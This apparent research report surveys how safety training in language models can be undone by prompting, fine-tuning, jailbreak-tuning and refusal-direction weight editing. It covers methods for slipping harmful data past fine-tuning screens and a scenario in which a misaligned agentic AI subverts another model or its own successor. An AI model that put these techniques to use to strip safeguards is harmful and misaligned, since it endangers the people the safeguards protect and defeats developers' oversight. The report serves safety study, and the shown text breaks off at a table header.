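# Whether safety training survives when a more capable AI can modify the model

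## What safety training changes in a model, and what access allows

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and stay within limits its developer sets. It happens after the model has learned most of what it knows, and it changes the model's weights, the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned. Anyone who can change the weights can also change the refusals, and researchers have known since 2023 that a short training run on a few dozen examples is often enough to do this.

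In the early experiments, people undid safety training by hand. AI systems can now do much of this work, including writing the manipulative prompts, preparing the training data and starting the training run. This report examines how well safety training holds up when another AI, possibly a more capable one, tries to undo it. The target model is the one whose safety behaviour is at stake, and the modifying model is the AI that prompts, retrains or edits it.

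### How refusal gets into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers show a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned a great deal of chemistry, biology and computer security, but it has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

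That habit comes from fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good answer. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers teach the model to refuse by mixing in harmful prompts paired with polite refusals. Few such examples are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

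Developers then usually train on preferences between answers. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, which it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022): people first wrote demonstrations, then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and their choices became a reward signal for further training. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), works from the pairs themselves. For a harmful prompt x, the preferred answer is a refusal r and the rejected one a harmful answer h, and training minimises

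−log σ( β [ log p(r|x)/p₀(r|x) − log p(h|x)/p₀(h|x) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model it started from, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable, relative to the starting model. The choice of refusals matters in practice. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that refusals written by people made the model refuse too much and forget other skills, so training used refusals that the model itself had produced under instruction.

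How much protection safety training gives depends on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same three base models in several ways and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. On one set of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 72.1%. Training on example answers reduced the rate to 31.0%, training on answers with written reasoning to 7.9%, and a preference method to zero. The preference-trained version also refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that only looked dangerous. All these figures measure resistance to prompts, in tests that did not modify the models' weights.

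Newer training methods aim for more flexible responses than a stock refusal. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and a reply. A student model trains on that reasoning and reply without the policy text. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward, used for GPT-5, that penalises unsafe output by severity and gives credit for whatever safe help the model can offer. Some base-model behaviour still remains after training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that students trained by deliberative alignment still produced some unsafe answers, and that their word-by-word probabilities were closer to the base model's in those answers than in safe ones.

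None of this training aims at what the model knows. The losses above concern which answer comes out, and a model can satisfy them perfectly while every fact from pretraining stays where it was. The best direct test comes from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, who stripped the safeguards from Llama-3 models of several sizes and measured compliance and knowledge separately. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology; the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazard-related biology hardly moved. It ran from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, safeguards or no safeguards. (The questions are themselves harmless, so they stand in for dangerous knowledge and do not measure it directly.)

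Studies of models' internals suggest the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where base models and their fine-tuned descendants store simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and found that the locations correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The internal signal that goes with refusing, however, had changed. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make the small model GPT2-medium less toxic and concluded that the capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

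### The first few words

Refusals nearly always begin the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%. A base model's training data contains many refusals, so the model can complete a refusal when given the opening words. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing only how the model begins its replies.

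Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions of models token by token over harmful answers and found that their predictions differed mostly at the first few positions. Such a limited change can look like successful safety training because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the product is also nearly zero, even if the second factor has not changed.

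An attacker only has to get past the opening of the model's answer. In a prefilling attack, which supplies the first few tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens. Fine-tuning has the same effect more permanently. Qi and colleagues trained the model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, with the largest changes again in the first tokens. They also extended the protection past the first tokens by training on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. This cut the success rate of the five-token prefill to 2.8%, though deliberate harmful fine-tuning still succeeded.

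Later work has mostly confirmed the finding and complicated the explanation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason why training concentrates on the opening of a response. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts its next words with some confidence, and confident predictions yield almost no learning signal. If the probability of the next token exceeds 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions at that position can be no larger than a constant times √(2ε). But they also inserted a short harmful span into the middle of a long refusal and found that it could make the rest of the answer harmful. Extending safety training past the opening is therefore not enough by itself, because the model also has to be able to turn back from harmful text at any point in its answer.

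Newer models have this weakness too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 tokens of prefilled harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that prefilling worked against every major current model with downloadable weights, although some reasoning models resisted generic prefills. Different training can reduce the weakness. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on preference pairs in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO, and the effect extended well past the opening of the response.

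Zhang and colleagues also found that, even while a model was writing a harmful answer, a simple classifier reading its internal activations could tell that the answer was harmful, with over 99.5% accuracy. This suggests that a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings, and that finding the parts of a model that handle refusal does not show that all of its safety depends on them.

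### Four kinds of access

What a modifying model can do to a target depends first on what it can reach.

At minimum, the more capable AI can send prompts to the target model and read its replies, as any customer can. It can then look for a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets the target to do what its safety training should make it refuse. It can try thousands of phrasings, sample several replies to the same prompt and, where the service permits it, write the start of the target's answer. None of this changes the weights, so a jailbreak's effect ends with the conversation unless someone reuses the prompt. The provider can also filter prompts and replies, close accounts and replace the model. OpenAI replaced a model in April 2025, when it reverted an update to GPT-4o that had proved too sycophantic.

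Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and hosts a private variant without releasing the weights. The customer can make a lasting change to the model's behaviour, but the provider can inspect the examples, test the result and choose the training method. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised attack success to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when Qi and colleagues used a loss that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. Providers do not always catch misuse. Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful texts for their experiments, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce a GPT model that answered every harmful query they tried. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that detecting disguised harmful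 training data remains an open problem.

A provider can't control what someone does with a full copy of a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while getting a closed model's weights would require theft or access from inside the company. The holder can fine-tune the model on anything, edit the weights directly (for instance to delete the "refusal direction", an internal signal associated with refusing), alter activations while the model runs, and switch off any external filter. No one can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month, and that OpenAI could not have withdrawn it as it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

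Computing requirements are a weak barrier to fine-tuning, largely because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) instead froze the original weights and trained a small add-on. For each large grid of weights, the add-on has two thin grids whose product is the change to apply. A grid with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA add-on of rank 8, a size used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000 and memory use to a third.

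Retraining a model takes suitable software and hardware as well as its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues, with eight high-end Nvidia chips, could not run their standard toolkit's removal methods on the largest Llama model and had to write a separate procedure for it. The fullest access therefore includes the weights, the tools and hardware to retrain them, and a way to put the result into use, such as permission to restart a service with a new model file. A modifying model with this access can train the target, test it, train it again if it still refuses, and install the version that no longer does, without a person having to approve any step. AI agents, which are models with tools that let them run code and operate computers, could plausibly hold such access. If the agent itself runs on the target model, it can change its own successor.

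### What it means to survive

Reports that safety training "survived" an attack can describe different outcomes. The simplest is that the model still refuses harmful requests. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate or the StrongREJECT score, which grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

A model may also stop refusing but lack the knowledge to give dangerous answers. Ordinary safety training does not remove that knowledge, as the Llama-3 results show. Developers have to remove it separately or, more promisingly, leave the material out of the training data. A model can also lose its refusals and keep its knowledge, but be so damaged by the tampering that its answers are of little use. Dombrowski and colleagues found a mild form of this damage. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage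 points, and by less in bigger models, whereas deleting the refusal direction left quality about the same. Such damage therefore protects only against attackers who choose a method that causes it.

A more capable modifying model might be better at some of these attacks than others. Skill at persuasion would help most when the model can only prompt its target. Research ability would help with fine-tuning, where small changes in the training settings can decide whether an attack on a supposedly tamper-resistant model succeeds. Speed lets the modifying model try more variations. A strong model can also write training examples containing things the target never learned, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers passing on advanced abilities with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

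It isn't obvious in advance which of these matters, if any. Six updates on 100 examples were enough to undo Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training, and a modifying model wouldn't need to be very capable to do that. When Pathmanathan and Huang tested teaching models to be safer, larger and more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students. But the weakest teacher seriously damaged its students' general ability, and one 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score. If harmful teaching works the same way, which they did not test, a stronger modifying model would make the tampered model more useful but no more willing to help with harmful requests.

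## Fine-tuning away refusals: a test of 21 open models

Removing refusals by fine-tuning took little skill from the start. In October 2023, several research groups showed that a safety-trained model largely stops refusing after further training on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues needed only a few such examples, and Xianjun Yang's group got similar results with a very small dataset.

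In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) worked on a larger model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which was the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Using LoRA, they retrained it on a single rented GPU for less than $200. They then asked both versions 783 harmful questions, in categories that included hacking, weapons and harassment. The original refused 618 and the retrained model refused 3. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, went from 62% to 63%, so the retraining caused no measurable loss. A simple jailbreak prompt was much less effective, and the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 30 to 50% of requests on another test.

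Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, so a rambling or useless answer counted as compliance. This weakness matters for everything that follows. They noticed that their larger retrained models gave more relevant and better reasoned harmful answers than the smaller ones, but they did not score this. They also argued that because nobody can recall published weights, a safe open-weight model would have to withstand every attack that anyone invents later, as well as those known at release. Later results have not weakened this argument.

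### Training a model to fall for a jailbreak

Companies that sell fine-tuning reacted by screening the training data that customers upload. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried the 2023 attacks on these services and found that the screening had improved enough to stop them. They then found another attack that worked.

Ordinary harmful fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Jailbreak-tuning also adds the same text to every harmful request in the training data, and the attacker adds it again when using the finished model. The text can be a known jailbreak, such as one that makes being helpful conflict with following safety rules, or one that asks for the answer in a cipher or a little-used language. It can also be a style instruction or an irrelevant phrase that serves only as a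 trigger.

To get past the screening, Murphy and colleagues hid a small share of harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. OpenAI's service accepted the mixture. Amazon's service, which offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, rejected it until they used different harmless examples. It also blocked training sets whose harmful examples contained no jailbreak, but accepted the more damaging ones that did. Google's Vertex AI service did not screen the data. A training job on these services cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours.

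The effect of the added text is clearest in runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 that used too few harmful examples for plain harmful fine-tuning to achieve much. On the StrongREJECT scale, a refusal scores 0 and more harmful answers score higher.

| Text added to each harmful example | Refusal rate | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| An irrelevant trigger phrase | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| An instruction about tone and context | 39.2% | 0.46 |
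| A request to answer in cipher | 52.9% | 0.20 |
| A jailbreak setting helpfulness against safety | 52.1% | 0.36 |

The last two rows have almost the same refusal rate but quite different scores. GPT-4 complied about as often in cipher, but its enciphered answers were much less convincing, which the refusal rate alone doesn't show.

With more harmful examples, the results were close to the top of the scale. In an earlier related report, *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Before training, all four refused almost everything and the highest score was 0.06, but afterwards they all scored above 0.8. The later paper's main comparison covered seven commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and jailbreaks that set helpfulness against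 safety gave the highest score on nearly every one. Several strong jailbreaks used only as prompts stayed below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the rest. However, Murphy and colleagues ran each jailbreak once, and some depend on repeated attempts.

The fine-tuned models mostly kept their general abilities. Of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, only GPT-4.1 mini got noticeably worse. Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, training on entirely harmful data rather than mostly harmless filler made a difference of around 50 percentage points. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the attack already worked nearly as well as it could with mostly harmless data.

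*Illusory Safety* hypothesizes that the added text helps so much because it concentrates the training on one weak point in the model's safeguards, while plain harmful examples spread the same amount of training over many. Some of the evidence fits. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts on the unmodified models also tended to produce more harmful models after tuning, but few of them worked well as prompts, so the correlation rests on few data points. The damage also appeared mainly when the jailbreak text was in the prompt. GPT-4 models tuned on jailbroken examples still refused most harmful requests that came without it, so a provider who checked such a model with ordinary harmful prompts would see little change.

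But the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because text that exploits no existing weakness when used as a prompt also makes fine-tuning more effective. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after plain harmful fine-tuning, and 0.7 or more when innocent style instructions were added to the same kind of examples. A consistent cue may make an exception easier to learn, since the model can comply when the cue is present and keep refusing otherwise. On the small Llama and Qwen models, though, trigger phrases gave no consistent advantage, and Murphy and colleagues say they don't have a complete answer.

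The commercial results come with two qualifications. First, *Illusory Safety* points out that a simple filter on the models' outputs would have stopped these particular attacks on closed models, and that the companies had apparently not applied one. Providers can fix this flaw in the service around the model, and Murphy and colleagues told some of the affected companies before publishing. Second, all of these models are now at least a year and a half old, so the tests don't show how today's fine-tuning services would respond. Neither qualification reduces the risk for open-weight models, where the attacker controls the filter and can use as much harmful data as they like.

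### How TamperBench works

By 2025 there were dozens of papers on fine-tuning attacks and defences against them, but they were very hard to compare because each used its own attacks, harmful questions and definition of success. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and ran it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, and others have been through post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

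Each model faced nine attacks:

- fine-tuning on harmless text, once on all the weights and once with LoRA, to imitate a developer who means no harm
- fine-tuning on harmful examples, again in both forms
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, using a trigger phrase, an instruction about style, and a jailbreak that sets helpfulness against safety
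- an attack that leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until the model complies

The three jailbreak-tuning attacks used only harmful examples, with no harmless filler, since nobody screens the data of someone who has downloaded the weights.

How well fine-tuning works depends on settings such as how fast and how long to train, so a researcher who tries only one set of values may conclude that a model is robust when the attack was just poorly tuned. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran each of eight fine-tuning attacks 40 times on each of the 21 models, with a search program choosing the settings, for a total of 6,720 training runs. The ninth attack, on the prompt's representation, ran at one fixed setting because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run, so its results probably understate what it can do.

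After each trial, the researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. For each model and attack, they discarded trials in which MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen by more than 10% of its original value, then selected the remaining trial with the highest harm score.

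### Why a ruined model can look dangerous

The 10% limit is there because heavy fine-tuning can destroy a model's abilities along with its refusals, and a judge that scores answers on compliance, detail and confidence may still rate them highly. A search that only maximises a harm score will therefore sometimes select a useless model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, the top-scoring version of Qwen3-8B under one attack had lost about 41 percentage points of MMLU-Pro accuracy. *Illusory Safety* describes a similar case, in which one retrained version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% for harm and refused only 1.7% of requests, better than the version the researchers finally reported. When they read its answers, they found that it no longer reasoned at all and that the quality had dropped badly.

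Without a limit on lost ability, TamperBench would partly measure how thoroughly an attacker can break a model. The limit also matches what most attackers want, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no use for a model that agrees to everything but can't write working code.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable measure of general ability, but not of every specific skill. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. Scores on a test of practical biology research skills, however, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. A tampered model could therefore stay within the limit but lose the skill an attacker needed, or exceed the limit and keep that skill. The MMLU-Pro sample is also small, at 560 questions. With an accuracy near 45%, chance alone moves the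 result by about 2 percentage points, and the limit allows a fall of only about 4.5 points.

### Every model failed

For all 21 models, including the five hardened ones, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe attack, which extends FAR.AI's finding from commercial services to models that anyone can download. Allowing a 20% loss of ability raised the scores further, most for two of the small Qwen3 models.

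Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows what lies behind these numbers.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy before tampering | about 0.45 |
| Average harm score after harmless fine-tuning | 0.35 |
| Average harm score after malicious attacks | 0.85 |
| Harm score under the worst attack | 0.88 |

With a starting accuracy of 0.45 and a permitted loss of 10%, any version with accuracy below about 0.405 was excluded, however harmful it looked. The average of 0.85 after malicious attacks uses the best remaining trial for each attack. The tampered models refused 10% of the harmful requests, and the judge rated their answers 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. Rescaling the two ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 gives 0.955 and 0.938, which average about 0.946. Multiplying this by the 90% of requests that the models did not refuse gives 0.85.

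The average malicious attack did almost as much damage to this model as the worst one, so an attacker did not have to find the single most effective method. Harmless fine-tuning also left the model with a score of 0.35, even though it was not intended to remove refusals.

These scores depend on the judge. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a small model trained for the purpose, the malicious average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76, though the main patterns stayed the same. Neither judge checks whether the harmful advice is correct, so a high score means only that the model complied and gave a detailed, plausible answer. The researchers also read ten answers from each of a handful of models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three of its ten requests before LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples and directly answered all ten after it.

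In another respect the results are a lower bound. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests which only send prompts to a model can't fully assess the risk from open weights, and that any such test finds only some of the harmful behaviour a model is capable of. The second point also applies to tampering tests. A search of 40 trials over a fixed set of attacks finds the worst result within that set, and other attacks may do more damage. A score for the finished model also can't show how quickly a safeguard fails. *TamperTest* (2026), a separate framework, can show this by tracking safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning run.

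### Does post-training help or hurt?

TamperBench found that safety-trained models were harder to corrupt than base models in one family and easier to corrupt in another. The table shows the average score after malicious attacks, as rated by the small purpose-trained judge.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
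| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Post-trained Llama models ended up more harmful than their base versions at every size, and post-trained Qwen3 models ended up less harmful.

Differences in instruction-following explain the Llama result. After tampering, the base and post-trained 8-billion-parameter models refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and the attack removed the refusals but left the instruction-following in place. Base models often don't answer a question at all. Before tampering, the smallest Llama base model just continued the text of the prompt in nine of the ten cases the researchers read, and it still sometimes did so afterwards. It scored lower because it is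 a worse assistant, so its score is little evidence of how safe it is.

Qwen3 shows signs of something closer to real resistance. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter version still refused 15% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, against 9% for the base version, and its answers were less specific. But at 8 billion parameters the refusal rates were 11% and 10%, and most of the remaining difference was in the quality of the answers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has not published the details of their safety training, so outsiders can't tell which part of it might be responsible. Hossain and colleagues say only that there "may be differences". Even on the most favourable reading, every one of these models is open to at least one very effective attack.

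### The hardened models

The five hardened models all start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each comes from a method that changes safety training before any attack, for example by simulating attacks during training. Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by each method's developers, so a poor result can't be due to errors in reimplementing the method.

One hardening method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), made a clear difference. After malicious attacks, a model hardened with TAR refused 38% of harmful requests, while the unhardened model refused 10%. Its average score on the purpose-trained judge was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the unhardened model. But its worst case was still above 0.74, and an attacker who can try several methods will use the one that works. The hardening also hurt the model's general performance. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while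 the other hardened models scored at least 40%. Some of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%.

After malicious attacks, most of the other hardened models refused about as often as the unhardened one, so whatever they gained from hardening did not come from refusals that survived the attacks.

The defences did worse here than published claims suggest, partly because the testers tried harder to break them. TamperBench includes fresh implementations of seven defences, and the researchers first checked most of them against fairly modest attacks. One defence, Booster, cut the harm score of a Llama-2 model after LoRA fine-tuning from 0.18 to 0.03. This is weak evidence of a strong defence, because the attack had reached only 0.18 on the undefended model, far below what a systematic search achieves on comparable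 models. The defences largely failed under systematic search. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe no matter who modifies it.

A defence could also pass every fine-tuning test and still leave the model open to other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model on their own machines may not need to retrain it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

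### Does the danger grow with size?

The 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison are small by current standards, though Hossain and colleagues also tested models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. The attacks on Llama 2-Chat 70B and on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model show that size alone does not protect a model. FAR.AI has tried to measure how much more dangerous it is for a larger model to lose its safeguards.

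*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology multiplied by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with. A model that refuses every request scores zero regardless of its accuracy, and one that complies with every request but has no relevant knowledge scores only what it gets by guessing. The safety gap is the difference between the score with safeguards and the score without them. The researchers measured it for Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and needed only about fifty examples to strip the safeguards by fine-tuning.

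The gap between scores before and after the safeguards were removed grew with model size. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that every model complied with 5% of requests before removal and 95% after, and that accuracy was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest, as in the test. The smallest model's score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The gap would widen from 0.49 to 0.77 although the safeguards were equally weak in both. The real compliance rates varied from model to model, but in this illustration the whole increase comes from the larger model's greater knowledge.

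TamperBench's results for small models support the same conclusion. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model reached an average score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one reached 0.84. The two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%, and the smaller one's lower score made it look a little safer mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

In these two studies, removing refusals from a larger model gives an attacker more capability, but the evidence does not show that refusals get easier to remove as models grow. The safety-gap figures are only a proxy for danger because they rest on multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues also used only two ways of stripping safeguards and small sets of examples, and they warn that broader data might give different results.

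### Most of the search is already automatic

A person designed the TamperBench attacks, but a search program chose the settings for nearly seven thousand training runs. The program proposes values, runs the attack, records the harm score and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. It is an ordinary statistical optimiser of the kind engineers use to tune any machine-learning system, and it has no understanding of language or safety training. Attacks tuned this way defeated the refusals of all 21 models. To do the same, an AI agent would need to be able to start such a search and wait for it to finish.

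With full access to the weights, a more capable modifying model could add little to the harm score itself, since a simple optimiser already gets most models close to the top. Commercial fine-tuning services left little more room for skill in 2025. Murphy and colleagues needed less than an hour, including ten minutes of engineering time, to make a version of GPT-4.1 that would help with anything.

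Capability might matter more in the parts of the work that the optimiser doesn't touch, such as supplying training data, judging the result and getting past a provider's screening. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, letting the search choose among more training algorithms made the attack no stronger, while a much larger set of harmful examples raised the best scores from around 0.63 to around 0.7. A model that can write good examples could supply them in quantity. People discovered only by reading the answers that the highest-scoring version of the DeepSeek model had stopped reasoning, and a capable modifying model could do that reading and discard the damaged version. Getting past screening involves guessing what a filter will catch and changing the data when the guess is wrong, so capability might help there too.

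The modifying model could also be weaker than its target. Murphy and colleagues include this case in their list of who might use their attack: a misaligned AI with "limited but agentic capabilities" might subvert a much more powerful model that is well aligned but open to fine-tuning. They did not test it. But nothing in the attacks described here requires the attacker to know more than the target does, and fine-tuning changes the target's weights whether or not the target would have refused the request.

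## Deleting refusal by editing the weights

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without training it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that one pattern in a model's internal activations largely determines whether it refuses. They also found a short calculation that edits the weights so the pattern can no longer appear. Users of open-weight models call this edit abliteration. It requires a list of harmful requests but no harmful answers, which are the harder part of a fine-tuning dataset to obtain.

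### The refusal direction

While a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations for each token. Each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list, and the final version determines the next token. The list also marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that some directions in that space correspond to particular concepts, such as the language or sentiment of the text.

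Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that goes with refusing. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and averaged the activations over each set. If μ is the average for the harmful instructions and ν the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction r is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

r = (μ − ν) / |μ − ν|

The result depends on which layer the researchers use and which of the last few tokens before the reply. They therefore tested all the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

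They did this for 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Before the intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Deleting the direction from the activations at every layer made refusals much rarer. Adding the direction made the models begin to refuse harmless requests. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 7B for three benefits of yoga, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". So refusing seems to depend on this direction, and the direction alone is enough to produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues don't claim to know what the direction represents. It could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

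### The edit in numbers

Deleting the direction from the activations has to happen every time the model runs. Changing the weights has exactly the same effect and only has to happen once. A layer writes to the activations through a grid of weights W, which turns an input x into an output Wx. The edit replaces the grid with

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

Here, multiplying an output by the matrix r rᵀ gives the part of it that lies along r, and multiplying by the matrix I leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by I − r rᵀ therefore removes the part along r and keeps the rest.

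Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and their averages are (6, 5) on harmful prompts and (3, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that one layer's grid W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and that the layer's input is (2, 1).

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the grid | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6) |
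| Output for the input (2, 1) | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Part of the output along r | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 |
| Part at right angles to r | 1 | 1 |

The edit reduces the layer's refusal signal from a strong 7 to 0. No other input can bring the signal back, because both columns of the new grid are at right angles to r. The rest of the output is unchanged.

In two dimensions, the edit destroys half of what the layer can express, but a model with 4,096 activations per token loses only one direction out of 4,096. This helps explain why the edit can do so little damage elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues applied it to every grid of weights that writes to the activations, which produced an ordinary model file that needs no special software. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, while the LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2-Chat 70B a year earlier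 had a budget of $200.

### The original tests

To compare the edit with known jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They ran the edited models with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The table shows attack success rates.

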